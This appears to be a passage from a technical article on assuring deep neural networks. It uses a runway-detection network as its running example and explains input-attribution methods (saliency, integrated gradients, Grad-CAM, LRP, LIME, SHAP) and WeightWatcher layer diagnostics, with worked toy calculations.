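# Input Attribution and Layer Diagnostics in the Assurance of Deep Neural Networks

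## Assurance of a neural network and the tools it draws on

Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use. With conventional software, engineers get much of that confidence from the design, because they know what each part is for. This is harder with a deep neural network, because its behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an optimisation procedure fitted to examples, and no engineer chose them for a reason. The usual check is a test score, which measures the network's error on examples that the developers kept out of training.

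Two families of tools provide information that a network's test score does not. Input-attribution methods, such as SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and saliency maps, rate each part of an input by its contribution to the output. Layer diagnostics, chiefly the software package WeightWatcher, examine the weights of each layer for signs of too little or too much training. Engineers can use both alongside uncertainty estimates, robustness tests and formal proofs, but how much each adds to an argument for safety is disputed.

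### Layers, weights and training

A network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a further list of numbers (the biases) and passes every entry through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If zᵢ₋₁ is the output of one layer, the output of the next is

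zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ is the weight matrix, bᵢ the biases and σ the nonlinear function.

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) gives an example of a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers with two entries each, two outputs and no biases. The first weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second (1, 3) and (−1, 2), and the third (1, 0) and (−2, −1). For the input (2, 1), the first layer produces 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. The second produces 3 + 3 = 6 and −3 + 2 = −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The outputs are then 6 and −12. If the first output stood for "runway" and the second for "no runway", the network would classify the input as "runway" because the first output is larger. The same twelve weights determine the outputs for every possible input. Without the ReLU steps, the three matrices could be multiplied into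 one, and each output would be only a weighted sum of the inputs.

Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the kind relevant here, every training example comes with a label, the correct answer. A cost function, or loss, measures how far the network's output is from the label. The training algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over the whole data set many times. The result is a fixed set of matrices. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can learn what the network does by reading any one of them.

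### The runway example

The running example is a network that finds the runway in images from a camera on an approaching aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a real system of this kind, Daedalean's visual landing system, as a worked example in its concept paper on machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration has flight-tested the system. A neural network locates the runway, conventional software tracks it from frame to frame and calculates the aircraft's position, and a display shows guidance to the pilot. The system only advises the pilot, but EASA assumes it could contribute to failures classed as high as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic".

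*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into three stages. A first network draws a box around the runway, a second finds key points such as the four corners inside the cropped picture, and geometry turns the corners into a position. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network for the second stage. It cuts a crop of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. A small final layer of about 1,500 weights then scores how much each patch should count towards each corner, and the estimated corner is the weighted average of the patch centres. Because the runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the original camera image, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres for a typical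 approach and camera.

No one expects such a network to work everywhere. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it has to work. Bougacha and colleagues define theirs in figures:

- The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the landing threshold.
- Its lateral path angle is no more than 3 degrees to either side, and its vertical path angle lies between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees.
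- It may roll by up to 30 degrees at the far end of the approach and by no more than 10 in the last 2,500 metres.
- The runway carries the standard striped threshold marking, and the weather is good.

Night and fog fall outside the domain. People set these limits, and nothing in the network's weights enforces them. When Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on runways inside the domain, it still found more than half of the runways in a band just outside it. An operator who wants the system to report no detections outside the domain has to build a separate check.

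### Underfitting, overfitting and generalisation

A network underfits when it makes large errors even on its training data, because it is too simple for the task or has trained too briefly. It overfits when it has learned accidental details of the training examples, so its errors are small on those examples but large on new ones. It generalises when it performs well on new data of the same kind as its training data.

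Valentin and colleagues trained two versions of their runway network, one starting from weights pretrained on a large general image collection and the other from random weights. The mean errors of the two versions are almost equal on the training images, at 1.6 and 1.7 pixels, but are 4.4 and 7.4 pixels on the test images. Training error alone would have given no reason to prefer either version. The better version has a median test error of 1.9 pixels, and they attribute its higher mean to images with large errors, in which something hides the runway or part of it lies outside the frame.

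The phrase "of the same kind" is an important restriction in the definition. Bougacha and colleagues collected about 110,000 images from five sources, including satellite-based virtual globes and flight simulators. They put roughly half the airports in the training set and half in the test set, so that no test runway had appeared in training. They then trained the first-stage detector eleven times on different mixtures of sources. The version trained only on the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images of unfamiliar airports and poorly on images from every other source. It generalised in the strict sense, but would have been useless over a real airfield that looked unlike X-Plane. Bougacha and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the simulator's runway models and textures.

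A related danger is a spurious feature, which correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. An example would be a particular building beside the runway at a frequently photographed airport. If the building also appears in the test images, the test score will not reveal the problem.

### Why requirements do not trace to code

Ordinary aviation software has a different safeguard. Under DO-178, the standard for airborne software, developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) explain in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that this tracing ensures that each line is there for a reason and that the developers have dealt with every requirement.

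The method is hard to apply to a neural network. The code that runs the network is mostly a general routine for multiplying matrices, and with other weights the same code could classify photographs of cats. A requirement such as "locate the corners to within two pixels in low sun" does not correspond to any line of that code or to any weight that anyone can identify. Gariel and colleagues observe that, if the computation is deterministic, the training code, the initial weights, the training data and the code that runs the finished model determine the network's behaviour before it receives any image. Developers can and should keep exact records of all four, although records of where the weights came from do not establish what the weights are for.

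Assurance therefore depends more on testing, which can provide only limited evidence. If the network had placed the corners well enough in all 47,472 test images that Valentin and colleagues used, and those images were independent samples of real approaches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 3/47,472, or six failures in 100,000 images. The target for large transport aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. The two figures have different units, and an advisory display need not meet the target by itself, but a test set of this size cannot demonstrate reliability close to that level. The independence assumption is also optimistic. Valentin and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from test data whether a network has a sound general method or exploits spurious correlations.

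EASA calls its response learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model generalises and is robust enough for its task. The guidance is still in development, and EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue for comment.

### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The international standard for such arguments, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), also covers properties besides safety, such as security and reliability, and distinguishes the parts of the argument. A claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is facts or information that support a claim, and an inference is a step that derives one claim from others.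 Claims and evidence form a hierarchy, with the broadest claims at the top and evidence at the bottom.

For the runway network, the top claim might be that its corner estimates are accurate enough for advisory guidance throughout the operational design domain. A supporting claim might be that the estimates depend on the runway and its markings, not on nearby objects. The evidence could be saliency maps for several hundred test images, in which the high scores fall on the runway. EASA describes saliency analysis of the Daedalean system as a way to catch reliance on unusual markings or adjacent objects.

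The claim follows from the maps only if the highlighted pixels drove the output and these few hundred images represent the whole domain. A critic can accept every map as genuine and still reject the claim by denying either assumption. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Most disputes about attribution and layer diagnostics concern premises of this kind, since hardly anyone doubts that the software computed the numbers correctly.

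ISO/IEC/IEEE ask for the scope, uncertainty and assumptions of each item of evidence. For a saliency map, the scope is one image. The standard sets no requirements on the quality of an assurance case's contents, so a well-structured case can still make a weak argument. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety engineers, gives more practical advice. It says that authors should justify any difference between the conditions in which they gathered the evidence and those the claim covers. They should also look for counter-evidence, because people who set out to support a claim tend to find support.

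### Five kinds of tool

Each kind of tool answers a different question about the runway network.

Attribution methods estimate which pixels a single output depended on. Layer diagnostics are meant to assess, from the finished weights, whether each layer looks well trained. Developers can already watch the loss during training for signs of overfitting or underfitting, as EASA describes for the landing system. Uncertainty estimation attaches a margin of error to the corner positions, and the landing system switches the guidance off if that margin is large enough.

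Robustness tests and formal verification both deal with changed inputs. A robustness test tries particular changes, such as blur, glare or a deliberately misleading pattern, and records what happens. Verification seeks a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, for instance that no change of less than a given amount to any pixel moves a corner by more than two pixels. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that testing needs less computation and copes with larger networks, but doesn't provide the guarantee that verification does. Gariel and colleagues point out a further obstacle for verification, which is that "works in all weather" is very hard to write as a mathematical property. The sets that engineers can state precisely are therefore often not the ones they care about most.

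| Kind of tool | Question about the runway network | Object of inspection | Data needed | Reach of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Which pixels drove this output? | The dependence of one output on its input | The image and, for some methods, a baseline such as a black image | One input |
| Layer diagnostics | Does each layer look well trained? | The weight matrices | None beyond the weights | The whole model, layer by layer |
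| Uncertainty estimation | How sure is the network of these corner positions? | The output and its margin of error | The image; labelled images to check that the margins are honest | One input for each estimate, many for the check |
| Robustness tests | What happens to the corners when the image changes? | Outputs on altered images | Labelled images and a way of altering them | Many inputs, namely those tried |
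| Formal verification | What holds for every image in a stated set? | The full computation, weights included | An exact description of the set and the property, often built around one image | Many inputs, namely every member of the set |

Layer diagnostics differ from the other tools in the fourth column because they need no images. This makes them useful when the training data are secret or lost. But they give the same results for two networks with identical weights, even if one is flown in clear weather and the other in fog, so other evidence must establish the link to any particular operational design domain.

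People use the word "interpretability" for attribution, sometimes for layer diagnostics, and also for research that tries to find concepts and circuits inside a network. Valentin and colleagues, for example, look for internal features that respond to runway edges and threshold markings.

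## How input-attribution methods score the parts of an input

An attribution method may score pixels, patches of an image, words or the columns of a table. The scores always refer to a single number that the network outputs, which the user must choose. For a classifier, this is usually the output for the winning class. For the runway network, it could be the horizontal position of one corner, and the scores for another corner may be quite different.

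### A network with two runway cues

A very small network is enough to show how the methods differ. Its input x₁ is 1 if the threshold stripes are visible and 0 if they are not, and x₂ does the same for the painted edge lines. The output is

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂),

where 1 means "runway" and 0 means "no runway". With neither cue, the ReLU receives 1 and the output is 0. With one cue or both, the ReLU receives zero or less and the output is 1, so either cue is enough. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network of this form to show where simple methods fail. The input to explain is (1, 1), an image with both cues.

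The most direct test is to remove a cue and run the network again. Since f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1, removing only the stripes or only the edge lines leaves the output unchanged. An engineer who scored each cue by the effect of its removal would give both a score of zero, although removing both cues would lower the output to 0.

### The plain gradient

The gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a picture, the saliency map. If S(I) is the class score for image I, they approximate it near the actual image I₀ by a linear function:

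S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

One gradient-based method scores each pixel of a colour image by the largest absolute value among the gradients for its three colour values. It uses the gradient of the raw class score rather than of the class probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

The method needs access to the network's gradients but no baseline. It requires a single backward pass, much like the one used in training to adjust the weights. The user decides how to combine the colour channels and whether to keep the sign or discard it by taking the absolute value.

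For the two-cue network at (1, 1), the ReLU receives −1. A small change to either cue leaves its input negative and the output at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). This is called gradient saturation, where the output has levelled off and the gradient is zero even for inputs that the output depended on. At (0.2, 0.2), where both cues are faint, the gradient is (1, 1). The saliency map can therefore be weaker for a clearly visible runway than for a faint one.

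*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a version with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The gradient there is zero too, but setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so a removal test reveals the dependence. With two redundant cues, neither the gradient nor removing one cue at a time reveals the dependence. Multiplying each gradient by the input value, a common variant called gradient × input, does not help because the product is still zero.

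### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to get past the flat region. The user chooses a baseline x′, and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α). Until α reaches one half, the cues add up to less than 1 and both gradients are 1. After that, both gradients are 0. Each integral is therefore 0.5, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

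The scores add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1. For any network and baseline, they add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Along the line between those two points, the output changes with α at the rate Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating each term from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the score for one feature, so the scores add up to the total change in the output. Other paths between the same two points give the same total but can divide it differently among the features, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the main methods into one notation.

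In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were usually enough, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total. In the two-cue network, for example, only nine of 20 steps fall before the bend (counting the gradient at the bend itself as zero), so each cue scores 0.45 and the total is 10% short. With 100 steps, each cue scores 0.49. The check catches this kind of numerical error but does not show whether the baseline was a sensible choice.

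### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, score regions instead of single pixels. Their method is for convolutional networks, whose layers keep the spatial layout of the image. Such a layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, and each map responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs. The user picks a layer, normally the last convolutional one. The method averages the gradient of the class score y over the Z positions of each feature map Aᵏ, uses that average as the map's weight, and adds up the weighted maps:

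αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

Software then stretches L to the size of the image and displays it as a heat map. The method requires one forward pass and a partial backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. The final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map leaves out anything that counted against the class.

The map is coarse because it has the resolution of the last convolutional layer, a 14 by 14 grid in the image classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues tested. On a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and the map cannot show which pixels within a cell mattered. This is a serious limit for tasks where an error of two pixels matters.

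The two-cue network has no grid, but x₁ and x₂ could stand for the strength of a "stripes" map and an "edge lines" map in a larger network. At (1, 1) both weights αₖ would be zero, so the heat map would be blank. Saturation in the layers after the chosen one therefore affects Grad-CAM as well.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the shares relevance. Suppose neuron j received the contribution zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ from each neuron i in the layer below, and that these contributions and the bias bⱼ add up to zⱼ. The basic rule passes j's relevance down in proportion:

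Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it. The total relevance is meant to be the same in every layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Biases disturb this because a fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of neuron j's relevance goes to its bias.

In the two-cue network, the output of 1 is the sum of a bias of 1 and a contribution of 0 from the ReLU neuron. The basic rule assigns all the relevance to the bias, so the cues score (0, 0). Bach and colleagues also allow the user to redistribute the bias's share to the neurons below, in which case the ReLU neuron receives a relevance of 1. Its pre-activation is −1, the sum of a bias of 1 and −1 from each cue, so each cue receives (−1/−1) × 1 = 1 and the bias receives −1. Dividing that −1 equally between the cues leaves them with (0.5, 0.5), so the scores depend on how the user chooses to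 treat biases.

The user also has to choose a rule for each layer. The basic rule gives huge values when zⱼ is close to zero, so the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, and the αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. The choice matters because in many networks the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that this happens when all the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that the ε-rule also gives scores similar to gradient × input, although a fairly large ε of 0.1 made the scores smoother.

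LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass but needs access to the weights and every intermediate value. Its rules apply directly only to layers of a certain form. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) eases this restriction by propagating relevance along the record of operations that PyTorch, TensorFlow and similar software already keep for computing gradients.

### LIME

LIME needs only the network's outputs, so an assessor can use it on a supplier's model without seeing the weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. For an image, the steps are:

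1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and run the network on all of them.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width.
4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the network's output from the list of superpixels present, by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for complexity.

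The coefficients of g are the scores. The user chooses the superpixels, the grey fill, the number of copies, the kernel width and the number of superpixels to show.

For the two-cue network there are only four copies: the original, one without stripes, one without edge lines and one with neither. Suppose LIME uses each copy once and g has an intercept. With Euclidean distance, if the kernel gives a copy missing one cue weight q, it gives the copy missing both weight q², and each cue's coefficient is q/(1 + q). A very wide kernel makes q almost 1 and the scores almost (0.5, 0.5). With σ = 1 the scores are about 0.27 each, and with a very narrow kernel they are close to zero. The network is the same in all three cases, but the kernel width changes how much the fit depends on the one copy whose output is 0.

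The running time depends on how many copies the network processes and how long each one takes. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per image for Google's Inception network. They also point out that if a network labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, no selection of superpixels can express the reason, and faster hardware cannot change this. The same would be true of a runway detector that depended on overall haze.

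### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time in every possible order, recording how much the output changes when i arrives, and averaging. From the baseline (0, 0), whichever cue arrives earlier raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. Each cue comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

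Computing the scores exactly requires evaluating v on 2ᵈ sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, or about a million sets, while the 256 patches of the runway network would require 2²⁵⁶. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives two methods that avoid exact computation. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights derived from the Shapley formula, and in practice it uses only a sample of the sets. The weights are infinite for the full set and the empty set, so the scores must add up to the whole difference in output. Like LIME, Kernel SHAP needs only the network's outputs. Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, which propagates differences from a reference input back through the layers in a single pass. Deep SHAP is much faster, but it needs access to the network's interior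 and only approximates the scores.

The user must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output given the known features, but in practice they estimate it by filling in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey call the first version conditional and the second interventional, and the two can differ widely when features occur together.

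Suppose that half the training images have both cues and half have neither, and that a different network ignores the edge lines and outputs x₁. The average output before either cue is known is 0.5. For an image with both cues, the interventional version gives (0.5, 0), because it still draws the stripes at random when the edge lines are known, so the average output does not change. The conditional version gives (0.25, 0.25). It gives the edge lines half the credit, although the network ignores them, because edge lines in these data always appear with stripes. The interventional version is the better choice for an engineer who wants to know whether the network depends on a building beside the runway. However, it runs the network on images with stripes and no edge lines, which never occurred in training, and the network's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real images.

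### Redundant cues and necessary cues

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. If the input to the two-cue network is (1, 3) instead of (1, 1), integrated gradients from (0, 0) give (0.25, 0.75), because x₂ increases three times as fast as x₁ along the line to the input. The Shapley values are still (0.5, 0.5), since either cue alone is still enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar disagreement for the function min(x₁, x₂) and called preferring one result "somewhat subjective".

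Agreement between them can also hide something important. A second network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), outputs 1 only if both cues are present. The table compares the two networks' scores at (1, 1).

| Method | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when one cue is removed | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LRP, basic rule | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
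| LIME, very narrow kernel | close to (0, 0) | close to (1, 1) |
| LIME, very wide kernel | close to (0.5, 0.5) | close to (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

For safety, these networks are very different. If glare hides the stripes, one still detects the runway and the other does not. Integrated gradients and Shapley values from the baseline (0, 0) do not distinguish them, because both methods divide up the difference in output between an image with both cues and an image with neither, and that difference is 1 in both networks. Removing one cue at a time does distinguish them. However, the removal test gives scores of (0, 0) for the network that needs only one cue, and would give the same scores for a useless network that always outputs 1. Integrated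 gradients from the baseline (0, 0) would separate these two, because only the useless network would have scores of zero. None of these scores is wrong, because the methods measure different things. The gradient describes the effect of a slight change, removal describes the effect of losing one cue, and integrated gradients and Shapley values describe shares of a difference from a baseline.

### The baseline as part of the question

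The last row of the table shows how much the baseline matters. A baseline of (1, 0) measures what the edge lines add to an image that already shows the stripes. In the network where either cue is enough, the edge lines add nothing, so there is no difference in output to divide. In the other network, they account for the whole difference. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

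The right baseline for an image is seldom obvious. Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline that carries no signal and gives a network output near zero, and they recommend a black image for object recognition. However, a black image is not neutral for a runway. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates integrated gradients into two factors, the distance between input and baseline and the accumulated gradients. If a pixel is black and the baseline is too, the distance is zero, so the pixel scores zero however strongly the network responds to it. Dark tarmac between white stripes would score little against a black baseline, and the stripes would score little against a white one, even though the network may well depend on the contrast between them.

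Other baselines include a blurred copy of the image and the average training image, which for large photograph collections is close to uniform grey. LIME's grey fill is also a baseline, even if its users do not call it one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats each choice of baseline as an assumption about what it means for part of an image to be missing.

Averaging over many baselines, an approach that *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, makes the scores depend less on any single baseline, but they still depend on the distribution of baselines chosen. If the four possible inputs of the two-cue network serve as equally likely baselines, only (0, 0) gives scores above zero, and the average is (0.125, 0.125). Weighting the baselines differently would change that average.

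Many users accept a default baseline. *Feature salience* (2026), for example, used the standard settings of Captum, a software library for attribution, and an all-zero baseline for SHAP. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises reporting the baseline together with the scores, because maps from different baselines may not correlate. If an assurance case includes a heat map without stating its baseline, the reader cannot tell what the map measures.

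### Methods in current use

The type of data seems to explain much of the choice between methods. Grad-CAM and its relatives are the most common in medical imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found them in 21 of 32 studies, compared with five for LRP, four for integrated gradients or saliency maps and two for SHAP. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, which also covers diagnosis and rehabilitation, found SHAP in about 21 of 36 studies, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. Among 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods, mostly to compare the results or get a different type of explanation.

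These figures come largely from work that set out to explain a model, so they overstate how common attribution is. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method. The figures also do not measure how often attribution appears in safety arguments.

### From one image to a data set

All the scores so far are local, meaning that each concerns one input, but a safety claim usually covers many inputs. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposed framework for Britain's National Health Service, uses SHAP for single predictions and in aggregate, and feeds the aggregate results into the hazard log and the clinical safety case.

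The usual way to aggregate scores is to take each feature's mean absolute score over the data. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) calls the results "makeshift" global attributions, because the local methods were not designed to describe a whole model. The absolute value hides whether a feature counted for or against the output, and the mean hides rare cases. If a runway detector depends on a building in one image out of 50, and the building scores 1 in that image and 0 in the rest, its mean score is 0.02. A feature that scores 0.5 in every image would rank far above the building, even though the detector's dependence on the building is the hazard.

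Averaging the scores at each pixel is also not very informative for photographs, because the same pixel position may show a stripe in one image and sky in the next. Engineers can instead measure what share of each image's total score falls inside the outline of the runway, and then examine the images with the lowest shares. The SP-LIME procedure, from Ribeiro and colleagues, also avoids averaging. It selects a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across the data, and a person reads those explanations one by one.

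## How layer diagnostics judge training from the weights

Layer diagnostics use only the finished weights, so they need neither an input to explain nor a baseline. The best-known tool, WeightWatcher, is based on comparing trained weight matrices with random ones. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) made that comparison for a range of image classifiers and found that training changes a layer's eigenvalues in recognisable ways. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, links these changes to how well a network generalises. Martin is the main developer of WeightWatcher and has co-written much of the literature on it.

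The procedure for each layer has seven steps:

1. Take the weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns. If it has more columns than rows, transpose it.
2. Form the matrix X = WᵀW/N.
3. Compute the M eigenvalues of X, whose distribution is the weight spectrum.
4. Compare the spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes random weights.
5. Choose the eigenvalue λmin at which the tail starts.
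6. Fit the tail exponent α to the eigenvalues from λmin upwards.
7. Label the layer according to α.

The fourth step is optional in the software, and the value of α does not depend on it.

### From a weight matrix to its spectrum

An eigenvalue of X measures how much the layer's weights stretch an input in one direction. If the eigenvalue is λ, the weights map an input of length 1 in that direction to a vector of length √(Nλ). The layer then adds its biases and applies the nonlinear function.

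In the small network with three 2 by 2 matrices, the first matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its X is the identity matrix, so both eigenvalues are 1 and the layer stretches every direction by the same factor, about 1.4. The second matrix has the rows (1, 3) and (−1, 2), and its X has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 6.5). The eigenvalues are about 6.55 and 0.95, so this layer stretches one direction by about 3.6 and the perpendicular direction by about 1.4.

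Two eigenvalues are far too few to fit a curve. *WeightWatcher*, the package's documentation page on PyPI, gives 50 as the minimum. If a layer inside the runway network expands each patch's list of 384 numbers to 1,536, then N is 1,536, M is 384, and the 384 eigenvalues are enough. The final layer, which places the corners, has 384 inputs and one score for each of four corners. It therefore has only four eigenvalues, and WeightWatcher would leave it out with the minimum set at 50.

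### The spectrum of random weights

Before training, the weights are usually independent random numbers with a mean of zero. For a large matrix of this kind, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the shape of the spectrum. If σ² is the variance of the weights (σ no longer stands for the nonlinear function) and Q = N/M, the density of eigenvalues is

ρ(λ) = Q √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ)

between the edges

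λ± = σ²(1 ± Q^(−1/2))²,

and zero outside them. The 1,536 by 384 layer has Q = 4. With σ = 1, Q^(−1/2) is 0.5 and the edges are 0.5² = 0.25 and 1.5² = 2.25. Practically all the eigenvalues of the untrained layer should therefore lie between 0.25 and 2.25.

The edges are exact only for infinitely large matrices. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) explain in *SETOL* that in a finite layer the largest eigenvalue varies around the upper edge by an amount of order M^(−2/3), or about 0.02 for M = 384. In the example, an eigenvalue of 2.27 would be unremarkable, but one of 3 would be hard to attribute to chance. The weights have to be independent, with the same variance and no extreme values, but they do not have to follow a normal distribution.

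Martin and Mahoney describe six patterns, ordered by increasing distance from randomness. In the first, the spectrum matches the law for random matrices. In the second, some eigenvalues extend past the upper edge, and in the third, a few separate from the rest as spikes. In the fourth, the random part starts to lose its shape, and in the fifth, the whole spectrum has a long, heavy tail with no clear boundary between signal and noise. In the sixth, which they consider pathological, one or a few huge eigenvalues dominate and the rest of the matrix contributes almost nothing. They found heavy tails in nearly all the large modern networks they examined.

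A spectrum that departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law shows that the weights are no longer independent random numbers of the kind the law assumes. Almost any training would have this effect, so the departure does not show that the network learned anything useful.

### Fitting the tail

WeightWatcher summarises the tail with a power law, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α). This α is unrelated to the α in integrated gradients. Doubling the eigenvalue divides the density by 2^α, which is 4 when α is 2 and 64 when α is 6. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues.

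The software estimates α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. For n eigenvalues in the tail, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on α is n ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin). Setting its derivative to zero gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin).

The table applies this formula to two invented tails. Five eigenvalues are too few for a real fit, so the example shows only the arithmetic.

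| Eigenvalues in the tail | n | Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 12, 24 | 5 | 4.45 | 2.1 |
| The same tail, restarted at 6 | 3 | 2.08 | 2.4 |
| 3, 3.3, 3.6, 4, 4.5 | 5 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| The same tail, restarted at 3.6 | 3 | 0.33 | 10.1 |

The formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number leaves α unchanged. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) prints the estimator without its initial 1, which would turn 2.1 into 1.1, although the paper's measured values come from WeightWatcher itself. Because important boundaries in the labelling lie at whole numbers, anyone comparing values of α from different sources should check the definition first.

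### The choice of where the tail starts

Moving the start of the heavy tail from 3 to 6 raises α only from 2.1 to 2.4. The light tail is much more sensitive, and moving its start from 3 to 3.6 raises α from 6.2 to 10.1. Martin and Hinrichs call an observed α above 6 "uninformative" for random matrices of the size they tested, because a tail that falls so quickly leaves little to measure. Chance variation also grows with α. For n independent values, the standard error of the estimate is about (α − 1)/√n, so with 50 values it is 0.14 at α = 2 and 0.71 at α = 6. Eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

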